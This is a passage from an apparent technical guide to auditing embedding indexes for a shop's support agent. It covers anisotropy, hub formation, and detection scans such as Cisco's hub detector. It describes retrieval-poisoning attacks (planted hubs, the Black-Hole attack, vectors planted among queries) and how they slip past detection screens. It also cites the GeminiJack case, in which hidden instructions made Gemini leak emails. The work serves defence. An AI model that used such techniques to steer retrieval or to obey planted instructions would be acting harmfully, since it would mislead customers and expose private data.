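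A model's published figure can't replace measuring the shop's own data, either. Parupudi reports an average cosine of 0.016 for the model all-mpnet-base on a mixture of seven datasets. Gao and colleagues got about 0.2 for all-mpnet on sentences from scientific papers and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Texts from a single source tend to have more in common than texts from a mixture, and a shop's policy documents probably have even more in common.

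### Does anisotropy harm ordinary retrieval?

Much of the concern about anisotropy goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which compared the vectors of randomly chosen words inside the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In almost every layer, the vectors occupied a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 in the last. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random pairs before interpreting any similarity.

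Auditors should be equally careful with thresholds. Suppose the shop discards every document that scores below 0.7. This would remove nearly every document unrelated to the query with all-MiniLM-L6, but about half might pass with E5-large, whose random pairs average 0.696.

Ethayarajh studied single words inside language models. Contrastive training for search usually spreads vectors out, but some current retrievers remain very crowded. *LatentRAG* (2026) reports that when e5-base-v2 embeds the whole of Wikipedia, the vectors lie extremely close to their mean direction, and suggests that a small error in a vector could then change the results completely. In the idealised space too, an error of a given size in the score is more likely to reorder results at *a* = 0.9 than at *a* = 0.3, because the scores differ by only about a fifth as much.

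The evidence on ordinary search is divided. In *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) transformed the vectors of two early retrievers to make them more isotropic, then used them to rerank documents. With the best method for each of three datasets, a standard ranking score rose by 5.2% to 8.1% for ColBERT and by 8.5% to 23.3% for RepBERT. However, one method made RepBERT slightly worse on two datasets. Another, whitening, both removes the shared direction and evens out the spread, so the gains can't be credited to either change alone. By contrast, *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports that making fine-tuned language models less isotropic improved their performance, and argues that earlier studies relied on faulty measures of isotropy.

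Newer experiments suggest that a shared direction does little harm by itself. Li and colleagues retrained a small Qwen3 embedding model with a penalty on similar document vectors. On a set of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while the ranking score stayed at 35.5 out of 100. Gao and colleagues note that bge-large, e5-large and all-mpnet perform comparably in practice, although their average cosines are about 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2.

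Uneven spread appears to be more damaging. Parupudi tested how well cosine similarity matched human judgements of sentence pairs. In the nine models with the most uneven spread, removing the ten directions of greatest variance raised the average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions held useful information. Most of the nine were plain language models without training for search, and the tests compared sentences rather than searching a collection. The result therefore applies most directly to teams that build an index from a language model's raw internal vectors.

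Gao and colleagues explain the mixed results differently, arguing that crowding harms retrieval when it comes from mixing several meanings in one text. An embedding model combines the parts of a text into one vector, roughly by averaging them. If ten sentences have an average cosine of 0.4 with one another, their combined vector has a cosine of about 0.68 with each sentence, on average, and lies closer to the middle of the collection. So if the shop's chunks combine refunds, opening hours and parking, a high anisotropy score may come partly from the chunking, and splitting the documents differently would be easier than replacing the model.

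### Whether crowded spaces are easier to manipulate

A model can search well and still be easy to manipulate. In the study that included the Harry Potter test, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared nine retrievers and found that some were much more vulnerable than others. Those using the dot product were generally more vulnerable. With the two versions of Contriever, a single planted passage reached the top ten for every test query on its topic. The planted passages had longer vectors than ordinary ones, and the attack succeeded more often when their vectors were longer. Unusually long vectors in a dot-product index can therefore be a sign of planted passages. Checking for them isn't a reliable test, though, because Ben-Tov and Sharif also produced passages with shorter vectors that passed a length filter and still had some success.

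Length has no effect under cosine similarity, so Ben-Tov and Sharif looked for another reason why attack success differed among the cosine models. Attacks on E5 consistently succeeded more often than attacks on MiniLM, and random texts were much more similar to one another in E5. Across the cosine models, attacks were more successful where anisotropy was greater. They suggest that when queries spread over a wider region, an attacker needs more planted passages to reach them all. The idealised space partly supports this idea, since a vector along the shared direction gains a larger advantage as crowding increases. But Ben-Tov and Sharif compared only a handful of cosine models, which also differ in training data and design, and they leave the question of cause to future work.

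Li and colleagues found a similar correlation in newer models. Across seven retrievers, the average cosine had a correlation of 0.91 with the success of planted passages on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. This is weaker evidence than the 0.91 suggests, because success rates there ranged only from 0% to about 10%, even with 50 planted passages, and they reported such a link only for MS MARCO, one of three collections. IsoScore had no significant correlation with attack success on any of the three.

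Across the seven retrievers, a higher average cosine also went with larger losses when queries contained spelling mistakes, with correlations above 0.9 on two collections. But retraining the Qwen3 model to cut its average cosine to 0.139 didn't consistently improve its results on misspelt or reworded queries. The crowding may therefore accompany some other weakness rather than cause it. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks on the retrained model, so it is unknown whether less crowding made it harder to manipulate.

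### Visibility within a topic and everywhere else

The same crowding may make planted items easier to find. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, studied hubs aimed at a single topic in a collection of 100,000 mostly financial and biomedical documents. They wanted to know whether an item could be prominent within its topic and go unnoticed elsewhere. With the model bge-large, items that reached fewer queries on other topics also reached fewer on their own:

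| Queries reached on the target topic | Queries reached on all topics | Planted items that the screen flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | under 0.1% | 35.5% |

The screen tests each new item against probe queries from the whole collection. A version that examined each topic separately caught no more hubs, because an effective hub for one topic was also visible on other topics.

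Pathak and Sharma attribute this to anisotropy, which they measure by averaging the queries on each topic and taking the cosine between each topic's centroid and the centroid of all queries. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the individual queries, so this measure is far higher than the average pairwise cosine. In the idealised space with *a* = 0.3, a typical pair has a cosine of 0.09, but the centroid of 20 queries has a cosine of about 0.8 with the shared direction. For all-MiniLM-L6, Pathak and Sharma's measure gives 0.466, while the average pairwise cosine in Parupudi's study is 0.018.

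| Embedding model | Cosine of topic centroids with the overall centroid | Topic hubs that the screen flagged |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.466 | 100% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.848 | 100% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.860 | 100% |
| gte-large | 0.952 | 100% |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.961 | 58% |

Stronger coupling between topics did not always make hubs easier to catch. Hubs were hardest to catch on e5-large-v2, even though its coupling was among the strongest, and the per-topic version of the screen did no better there. The screen caught every topic hub on MiniLM, where the coupling was weakest. Pathak and Sharma describe their geometric explanation as consistent with the results but not proved by them, and five models are too few to settle it.

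They also found an exception in TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers with only 50 queries and little in common with the other topics. A planted item there could be effective within the topic, remain almost invisible elsewhere and escape both versions of the screen. A shop's screen might miss a planted item in a similar way if the shop added a small, specialised collection, such as safety notices for lithium batteries, and drew its probe queries mainly from customers asking about deliveries.

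### Using the score in an audit

An anisotropy score is most useful for comparisons over time. If the average cosine similarity between the shop's documents rises from 0.30 to 0.45 between two audits, either the embedding model or the mix of documents has changed, and the auditor can check the version records to find out which. The score also shows how similar unrelated documents typically are, which helps the auditor judge whether a threshold or an individual similarity is meaningful. Testing for hubs early is sensible if the space is strongly crowded or the index uses the dot product.

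A low score doesn't make an index safe. The chat application in the Harry Potter test used MiniLM, one of the least crowded models in these comparisons, and the attack still worked. The score also can't reveal a few planted items. Ten planted vectors could appear in the results of most searches, but adding them to an index of a million changes the average cosine by less than 0.00005, wherever they lie. Finding them requires measuring each item, starting with how many queries retrieve it.

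## Finding items that are retrieved too often

### Counts, hub rates and skewness

To find hubs, an auditor runs a set of probe queries and counts how many of the top-k lists contain each stored item. This count is the item's k-occurrence, and dividing it by the number of probe queries gives the item's hub rate. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) used every point in a dataset as a query for the others. An audit should instead rely mainly on queries like the ones the agent sends, because queries and stored items can lie in different parts of the space.

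If *Q* queries each retrieve *k* items, they fill *Qk* slots, so the mean count in an index of *N* items is *Qk*/*N* regardless of how the vectors are arranged. In an index of 10,000 items, 2,000 probe queries with *k* = 10 fill 20,000 slots, and the mean count is 2. An item retrieved by 400 of those queries has a hub rate of 20% and a count 200 times the mean. Because the total number of slots is fixed, the extra slots a hub fills leave fewer for other items.

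There is no natural cutoff for calling an item a hub. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) uses a definition from earlier work, a count more than two standard deviations above the mean. That cutoff is too loose for an alarm, because about 530 of the 10,000 items would exceed it if the 20,000 slots were filled at random.

Skewness describes the whole index:

$$S = \frac{E\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3}$$

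where *N*ₖ is an item's count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the counts. Skewness is 0 when the counts are symmetrical around the mean and positive when a few are very high. If queries return nine items once each and a tenth item 11 times, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 3 and the skewness is 72/27, or about 2.7. The figure also depends on the size of the scan. Random filling gives a skewness of about 0.7 when the mean count is 2, but 2.2 when it is 0.2, so an auditor should compare only scans with the same mean count.

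### Why some items become hubs

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

In 100 dimensions, the points lie about 10 units from their mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The directions from the mean to any two points are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between the points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the mean. Two typical points are therefore about √(100 + 100), or 14.1, apart. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean, at 8.6, is only about √(74 + 100), or 13.2, from a typical point. That difference of 0.9 is about one standard deviation of the distances from a typical point to the others, and the more central point is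 closer in this way to nearly every other point. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, once there are enough dimensions, this gap widens as more are added.

They also examined 50 real datasets, where skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. Hubs usually lay near the mean of their own cluster, which matters for an index whose documents cluster by topic.

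*GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) favours a different explanation, from a 2013 paper by Low and colleagues. On this view, hubs come from differences in density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where points are denser, so points there appear in more neighbour lists. Edges have a similar effect, because a point near an edge has neighbours only further in. The paper compares 20,000 normally distributed points in 32 dimensions with the same number spread evenly over a sphere. Only the normally distributed set had hubs, which were near its centre.

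This comparison rules out the strongest claim about dimension, Lopez Fune's claim that hubs arise in high dimensions whatever the distribution. Radovanović and colleagues had already found that normally distributed points produced no hubs under cosine similarity, because no direction was more central than any other. The two explanations are otherwise compatible. For hubs to form, some places must be more central or denser than others, and extra dimensions then magnify the difference.

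Hubs come from density, even though the centre of a collection is often nearly empty. A normal distribution is densest at its centre, but in high dimensions the central region has so little volume that hardly any points fall in it. The few that do are close to everything else, as an item planted there would be.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, so it effectively treats them as points on a sphere. Evenly spread points would produce no hubs, but anisotropy and topic clusters make the spread uneven. Salvy and colleagues report that neither projecting real data onto a sphere nor collecting more data removes the hubs. The embedding model makes a large difference. *HypRAG* reports that a way of computing embeddings that kept documents from collapsing towards the centre cut skewness to about a quarter of its level with ordinary averaging. A scan therefore needs repeating whenever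 the embedding model changes.

### How large a planted hub can be

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, gave an early measurement for text. They added passages to a collection of 2.6 million and counted the test questions for which at least one reached the top 20:

| Embedding model | 1 planted passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
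|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned for search | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Several passages can divide the queries among them, which lowers the hub rate of each. With DPR, 50 passages reached 18.8% of questions, so their hub rates must average at least 0.4%. That is still about 500 times the average for the whole collection, which is 20 in 2.6 million.

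The planted passages also read unnaturally, never appeared in the results of a standard keyword search, and almost never worked on a different embedding model. An easy check is therefore to see whether a keyword search or a second embedding model also retrieves a suspect passage, though Zhong and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to write fluent text.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Fnu and colleagues, 2024), the image-search study with the 84% hub, used 25,000 captions to search 5,000 photographs. With ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images and sound in one space, a single altered image ranked first for 21,136 captions. The most popular ordinary image ranked first for 102, which was 20 times the mean. The altered image had been fitted to only 100 captions, so an auditor can expose such a hub without using the attacker's queries.

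Searching across types of data helps explain the size of the effect. Photographs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.311 with their own captions, while the altered image averaged 0.392 across all the captions. When Zhang and colleagues used bird photographs to search for other bird photographs, the planted hub was much weaker, and with one model it ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

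The damage also depended on k, the number of results retrieved. With ImageBind, the share of captions whose top result was a correct photograph fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with a correct photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one planted item takes up only one slot. An agent that reads ten results would usually still receive a correct one, along with the hub.

### Running the scan

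The auditor first chooses the probe queries. For the shop's support agent, most should be a random sample of its past queries, with extra ones for rare but important subjects such as large refunds. Finding weaker hubs takes more probes. *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, by Dong, Zeng and colleagues, shows that when each search returns one item (k = 1), about 2 ln(*n*)/*p* sampled searches are very likely to put the top hub on a shortlist, where *n* is the number of items and *p* is the share of searches that return that hub. For 10,000 items, that is about 90 searches if the share is 20%, but 9,200 if it is 0.2%.

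The searches should use the agent's own k, similarity measure and approximate-search settings. If the agent uses a reranker, the auditor should count twice, once for the retriever's shortlist and once for the items that reach the language model. Counts can also give more weight to higher ranks.

The next step is to standardise the counts. The usual z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but a large outlier inflates both, as SAS (2012) demonstrates in *Detecting outliers in SAS*. Take the counts 1, 2, 2, 3 and 400. The mean is 81.6 and the standard deviation 159, so the last item scores only 2.0, below the common cutoffs of 2.5 and 3. A robust z-score uses medians instead:

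$$z = \frac{N_k - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the counts from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Here the median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the item with 400 retrievals scores 268.

In many real indexes, the MAD is zero. If 6,000 of the 10,000 items are never retrieved, more than half the counts are 0, so the median and the MAD are both 0 and the formula divides by zero. Pathak and Sharma avoid this in one of their scores by setting a minimum for the denominator, equal to the effect of a single query. For retrieval counts, that minimum is 1, so the item with 400 retrievals scores 400. But an item with 6 retrievals scores 6, which would pass a cutoff of 5 even though its count is only three times the mean.

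When the minimum applies, the auditor should therefore rank items by hub rate instead of reading the score as a number of standard deviations. The cutoff can be set from a sample of ordinary documents, for example at the rate that only 1% of them exceed. Running more probe queries may also bring the median above zero, but not if most items lie where no query would retrieve them.

The auditor then checks how widely each item's retrievals spread across topics. Suppose the probe queries fall into 20 topics, and *p*ⱼ is the share of an item's retrievals that come from topic *j*. The normalised entropy is

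$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p_j \log p_j$$

which is 1 if the retrievals are spread evenly and 0 if they all come from one topic. An even split between two topics gives 0.23. A high score is suspicious for a document about one product but normal for a page of contact details.

For the last measurement, the auditor repeats the searches after slightly changing the queries, either by rewording them or by adding a little random noise to their vectors. If an item was retrieved 400 times before the change and 390 times after, its retrieval rate is stable, whereas a drop to 130 would show that the rate depended on the exact queries. Stability doesn't distinguish planted hubs from natural ones, because any item near the centre of many queries will be stable. Finally, the auditor ranks the suspicious items and sends the highest-ranked ones to reviewers.

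### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

Cisco's open-source *Adversarial Hubness Detector* runs this kind of scan. Its developers planted hubs in three small collections and searched each with 10,000 probe queries at k = 20. Half the probes were randomly chosen stored items, and half were cluster centres. The review budget is the share of items that people will inspect, starting with the highest scores.

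| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Review budget | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (photographs of food) | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% (10 items) | 9 |
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% (20 items) | 10 |
| MS COCO (general photographs) | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% (10 items) | 9 |
| MS COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% (20 items) | 10 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% (5 items) | 5 |

The 90% and 100% recall figures therefore correspond to nine and ten hubs in each photograph collection. Pathak and Sharma also ran the detector on their own 100,000 documents, and it again found every planted hub at a budget of 0.4%, or 400 documents.

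The tool combines several scores. On Food-101, the retrieval count alone found 40% of the hubs at a 0.1% budget and 80% at 0.2%. Adding the spread across topics raised these figures to 50%, the most that five reviews could find, and 100%. There were only ten hubs, so these gains are one and two items. The full tool found only 90% at the 0.2% budget, so the exact contribution of each score remains uncertain. The spread score is clearly useful for finding general hubs, which averaged 0.92, but it can't help find hubs aimed at one topic, which averaged 0.06.

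The stability score is meant to catch a different kind of planted item, made by averaging the vectors of varied documents. When noise was added to the queries, the retrieval counts of these items changed by up to 68%, compared with less than 4% for the main planted hubs. But this test used 15 times the tool's default noise, so it provides little evidence about small changes to a query. For a vector of 512 numbers, the cosine between the original query and the altered one is about 0.98 with the default noise and about 0.28 with the noise in the test. Another check groups near-duplicates, in case an attacker has spread one message over many copies.

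### One million passages and a thousand reviews

The developers also scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted items to see what scores the tool normally gives. The 99th-percentile score was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage reached 10. The planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17, so the developers suggest investigating anything above 10.

That cutoff needs more evidence, because the scores for planted hubs came from collections of about 5,000 items and nobody planted a hub in MS MARCO. The developers say they used the same configuration for both. If so, the probe queries filled 200,000 result slots in each collection, for a mean count of about 40 per item in the small collections and 0.2 in MS MARCO. At least 800,000 MS MARCO passages would then never have been retrieved, making the median and the MAD both zero. The paper doesn't explain how the tool scales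 scores in that case, so a score of 10 may not mean the same thing in MS MARCO as in the small collections. An auditor can test the cutoff by adding a few harmless, marked hubs to a private copy of the index and checking where they rank.

A review budget set as a percentage also grows with the index. It selects the highest scores whether or not anything is wrong, so 0.1% of a million items always means 1,000 reviews, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. If the index held five planted hubs and the list included them all, the other 995 reviews would be false alarms. The tool's default labels mark the top 1% as high risk, which is 10,000 items in a million. A fixed cutoff on the hub rate, checked with marked hubs, would keep a clean index from producing a full list of suspects every time.

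### What a count can miss

Unrepresentative probe queries can hide a strong hub. Suppose 20 of the shop's 2,000 probes concern warranties, and a planted page appears in the results for half of them. Its hub rate in the scan is only 0.5%, although it would affect half the customers asking about warranties. Even representative queries give imperfect counts. When Pathak and Sharma used about half of their available queries, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the full counts, compared with 0.98 when they used all the queries. Some planted vectors can also lie in regions that none of the probe queries cover.

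An item that affects only a few queries may not have an unusually high retrieval count. In Zhang and colleagues' study, hubs aimed at captions containing a chosen word reached the top ten for 61.7% of those captions, but for only 0.7% of all captions. That is about 175 retrievals, compared with a mean of 50. Counting retrievals within each topic can help find such items, but an item planted for a single question may be retrieved only once. A few retrievals can still do serious harm. In the Cisco blog post introducing the detector, Chang, Habler and Narajala cite an attack called GeminiJack, in which hidden instructions in one shared document caused Google's Gemini to leak private emails. They don't report how often the document was retrieved, so we can't tell whether it was a hub.

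Robust scores are worse at detecting planted items when those items make up a large share of the index, because the planted items shift the median and compete with one another for slots. In the example index, 3,000 planted items would average fewer than 7 retrievals each even if they filled every slot. The detector's developers measured the chance that a planted item scores higher than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five collections, it averaged 1.00 when up to 2% of items were planted, 0.92 at 10% and 0.82 at 30%. For a collection of computer code, it fell to 0.62.

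Natural hubs cause the opposite problem. Pathak and Sharma's screen flagged 86% of the natural hubs in their first collection and 94% in a second. They conclude that the count alone can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, which is true at their cutoff, a hub rate of only 0.07% (about 4 of 5,571 probe queries). But 99% of the natural hubs in the first collection had rates below about 0.3%, while one of the planted topic hubs reached 6.6%. Sorting by hub rate would have put such strong planted hubs near the top. Sorting won't work everywhere, as the small gap in the bird-photograph test shows.

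### Hubs without an attacker, and how to judge them

A natural hub can steer an agent just as a planted one can. Suppose the shop's general terms of sale mention orders, deliveries, repairs and refunds, so their vector lies near the middle of the collection and 30% of queries retrieve them. With k = 3, the document makes up a tenth of what the language model reads from the policy index. For the customer with the broken parcel, it could push the refund policy out of the top three results.

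The same can happen with tools and memories. A vague tool description, such as "handles customer requests", could make the shortlist for most requests and displace the refund tool. A note that an earlier customer accepted a replacement could be retrieved for most complaints, and the agent might copy that outcome. Ashrafi and Roth argue that balanced training data would not prevent hubs from favouring majority topics, because the items in the index form their own crowded regions.

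A reviewer should therefore ask two separate questions: whether the item does harm, and whether someone planted it. For the first, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting only the irrelevant queries that retrieve an item. In their bird collection, some natural hubs appeared for up to 100 queries, but an average of 28 were relevant, leaving about 72 mistaken retrievals. For the shop, a reviewer could read 50 randomly chosen queries that retrieved each suspect:

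| Flagged item | Hub rate | Relevant queries out of 50 | Hub rate from irrelevant queries | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | 25% | 44 | 3% | Policy team, three years ago |
| General terms of sale | 30% | 12 | 23% | Policy team, two years ago |
| Supplier's page on phone cases | 20% | 1 | 20% | Automatic import, last week |

The contact details can stay as they are. The general terms do the most harm by this measure, but nothing suggests that anyone planted them, and splitting them into separate sections may be enough. Deleting a natural hub is often a poor remedy because, as Salvy and colleagues point out, the next most central items then become hubs. The auditor should therefore repeat the scan after any change. Correcting the similarity scores is another option.

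The supplier's page is worth investigating because it is new, came from outside and matches almost none of the queries that retrieve it. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. The reviewer should also look for unnatural text, find out who submitted the page, and check whether keyword search or a second embedding model returns it for the same queries. If these checks support the suspicion, the shop can remove the page from the live index but keep a copy of its text, vector and retrieval records to test later whether it changed what the agent did.

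## Checking empty regions and vectors that do not match their text

A retrieval count can miss an item that lies where none of the probe queries land. Auditors can look for such items more directly by measuring which parts of the space are nearly empty and examining what has appeared there. They can also check that each stored vector was computed from the text stored with it.

### Why an empty centre is close to everything

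In a cloud of points with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, a point's squared distance from the centroid averages 1,000, the total variance. The squared distance between two points averages twice that, as in the earlier example with 100 dimensions. Typical distances are therefore √1,000, or about 31.6, to the centroid and √2,000, or about 44.7, between points.

The squared distance to the centroid varies little, with a standard deviation of about 45. A point half as far from the centroid as usual would have a squared distance of 250, which is 17 standard deviations below the average. It would have to be close to the centroid in nearly all its coordinates at once, which practically never happens. The centre therefore stays empty, although a vector placed there would be closer to a typical item than most other items are.

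To become the nearest neighbour, though, that vector has to be closer than every other item, and a large index gives each item many chances of a close neighbour. Li and colleagues, whose study of vector databases found these empty centres, prove a condition under which the centroid wins. For *n* items drawn from a normal distribution, and an accepted failure probability δ, the condition is

$$2\left(V - 2\sqrt{W t_2}\right) > \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\left(V + 2\sqrt{W t_1} + 2\lambda_1 t_1\right)$$

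*V* is the total variance (the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues), *W* is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The terms *t*₁ = ln(2/δ) and *t*₂ = ln(2(*n* − 1)/δ) allow for chance. The right side is a conservative upper bound on one item's squared distance to the centroid. The left side is a conservative lower bound on its squared distance to the nearest other item, and it shrinks as the index grows. If the condition holds, the item is closer to the centroid than to any other stored item, with probability at least 1 − δ.

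With 100,000 items and a failure probability of 1%, *t*₁ is 5.3 and *t*₂ is 16.8, which gives:

| Cloud | Left side | Right side | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 directions, variance 1 in each | 1,481 | 1,156 | Holds |
| 100 directions, variance 1 in each | 36 | 157 | Fails |
| 1,000 directions, half of the same total variance in 50 of them | 810 | 1,440 | Fails |

With equal variances, the condition first holds at about 460 directions. An index that fails it can still be at risk, because both limits are conservative. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centroid was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but it usually was already in 100 and always was in 1,000.

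The last row of the table shows why unequal spread weakens the effect. When a few directions hold much of the variance, distances depend mainly on those directions, so two items that happen to agree along them lie close together. A shared direction strengthens the effect under cosine similarity, because it can bring the centroid closer to every item than the items are to one another. Li and colleagues measured this advantage on HotpotQA, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions that require combining several facts. With three embedding models (BGE, Contriever and GTE), an item's similarity to the centroid was 0.23 or 0.24 higher than its average similarity to other items. The average gap can't exceed 0.25, since it equals ‖*c*‖(1 − ‖*c*‖), where ‖*c*‖ is the length of the centroid.

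### Topic clusters have empty centres too

A real collection covers many topics, and its global centroid may lie far from all of them. But each topic forms a smaller cloud with an empty centre. A vector at that centre has to outrank only the items in its cluster, which is easier because there are fewer of them. For a cluster of 100 items, the condition requires about 310 equal directions instead of 460.

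Real embeddings show the same pattern. Li and colleagues embedded up to 100,000 HotpotQA documents with three sizes of BGE and measured how often a centroid was closer to an item than any other document was. The global centroid was closest less often as the collection grew. The centroids of clusters of about 100 documents were closest more than 74% of the time under cosine similarity at every collection size. Results were similar for queries not used to compute the centroids.

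The Black-Hole Attack, as Li and colleagues call it, plants vectors near these cluster centres. They tested it with Contriever, BGE-base and GTE-base, adding planted vectors equal to 1% of the collection. Under exact search, the results across the three models were:

| Collection | Top-ten places held by planted vectors | Queries with at least one in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
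| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

Approximate search gave no protection. The effect was much weaker on three older collections with vectors of only 96 to 128 numbers, where planted vectors held 11% to 26% of the places. This fits the theory, although those vectors also came from different kinds of model, so they differ in more than length.

At a 1% share, the attack added about 90,000 records to MS MARCO's roughly 9 million passages, which a routine check of record counts or write logs ought to reveal. With a tenth as many planted vectors, they still took 41% of the top-ten places in Contriever's results on HotpotQA, but only 15% on MS MARCO and 17% on Natural Questions.

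Li and colleagues also ran a complete question-answering system, LongRAG, on poisoned collections. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on a similar set called 2WikiMQA, and from 23.2 to 7.5 on a harder one called MuSiQue. We can't tell from these scores whether an attacker could choose which wrong answers the system gave.

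### Measuring the gaps in an index

The simplest measure of sparseness is the similarity between a query and its *k*-th nearest item. Suppose the shop's support agent reads three documents, and for most customer queries the third has a similarity of about 0.75. If the third document for questions about battery recycling has a similarity of only 0.45, the index holds little on that subject, and a planted item would need to score only just above 0.45 to be among the three the agent reads. Li and colleagues found that planted vectors took fewer places in the results when a query had close matches among the genuine documents.

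Planted items also fill the gap they exploit, so the current index may no longer show it. The auditor should therefore run the same queries on an older, trusted version of the index and compare the results. If the third result's score for recycling questions has risen from 0.45 to 0.70, either the shop has added proper recycling documents or the index contains new items that need investigating.

The auditor can take the same measurement from each stored item, but the results are easy to misread. In the 1,000-dimensional cloud, an ordinary item is typically 44.7 away from its neighbours, while an item at the centroid is only 31.6 away from its neighbours. An item planted in an empty centre therefore appears to be in an unusually crowded place. A search for items far from their neighbours would miss it, so the auditor should also examine items that are unusually close to theirs.

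A more specific test for centres is to count the items near them. The auditor computes the global centroid, measures every item's distance from it and counts the items within, say, half the median distance. The count should be close to zero. The auditor then divides the index into clusters and repeats the count in each, trying several cluster sizes because a centre at one scale may not be one at another. Ordinary documents that summarise a topic may lie fairly near its centre, so the auditor should set the alarm level using counts from the trusted older index.

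Li and colleagues tested a published filter of this kind, SeCon-RAG, which flags vectors too close to cluster centres. With 10,000 clusters on HotpotQA, it caught 98.3% of the vectors planted at the centres of document clusters, but only 13.5% of those planted at the centres of groups of queries.

This happens because queries and documents can occupy different regions. Customers write short questions and the shop writes policies, and many embedding models place the two kinds of text apart. If *c*_q is the centroid of the queries and *c*_d that of the documents, both computed from vectors of length 1, the size of the gap between them is

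$$\|c_q - c_d\| = \sqrt{\|c_q\|^2 + \|c_d\|^2 - 2\,c_q\cdot c_d}$$

The three terms come from the average cosines in the anisotropy measurements. If the average cosine is 0.50 between queries, 0.40 between documents, and 0.25 between queries and documents, the gap is √0.40, or 0.63. If the average between queries and documents were 0.44, the gap would be only 0.14. The comparison needs all three averages because a model with a strong shared direction gives high cosines even between queries and documents that form separate groups.

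*Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) describes text and image embeddings as forming separate, distant clusters. Ordinary tests of search quality can miss a large gap between them. When text is used to find images, every candidate is on the same side of the gap, so a uniform offset doesn't affect the ranking, as *Chaos in the Text* (2026) explains. If the gap lowers every image's score by 0.2, the images keep their order. But an item planted on the queries' side avoids the penalty and can outrank them all.

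Tests by Li and colleagues support this account. Vectors planted among queries took more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 collections. On the other four, queries and documents lay close together and the attack had little effect.

### Probes should resemble real queries

The same gap can undermine a retrieval count. Li and colleagues tried a defence that used a small sample of stored vectors as probes, counted how often each item appeared in their results and removed the items that appeared unusually often. The table shows the share of top-ten places held by planted vectors before and after this cleaning:

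| Collection | Vectors planted among documents | Vectors planted among queries |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97% → 7.09% | 93.36% → 91.90% |
| MS MARCO | 54.87% → 1.50% | 38.99% → 17.37% |
| Natural Questions | 52.91% → 1.63% | 81.45% → 68.13% |

With the defence in place, ordinary search kept about 95% of its correct results. But the probes were documents, so they mostly retrieved items near other documents. On HotpotQA, they rarely retrieved the vectors planted among queries, although real users' questions retrieved those vectors constantly. The published tests of Cisco's hub detector also used stored items and cluster centres as probes, so its high detection rates may not carry over to items planted among queries.

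Probes should therefore resemble the queries the agent sends, after any rewriting. An auditor can check this by using the gap formula to compare the probes with a sample of logged queries. If this gap is much larger than the gap between two random samples of logged queries, the probes come from the wrong region. Stored items are still useful as additional probes because they can reach documents that recent customers haven't asked about.

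Li and colleagues didn't repeat their defence with real queries as probes, so nobody has measured how much this would improve it. Even with real queries, there may be too few results for any single planted vector to stand out. Their MS MARCO tests used 3,000 queries with ten results each, but there were about 90,000 planted vectors. If those vectors had filled all 30,000 places, there would still have been only one appearance for every three vectors. An auditor who suspects many planted items should therefore add up the appearances for each group of nearly identical vectors.

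### Isolated clusters

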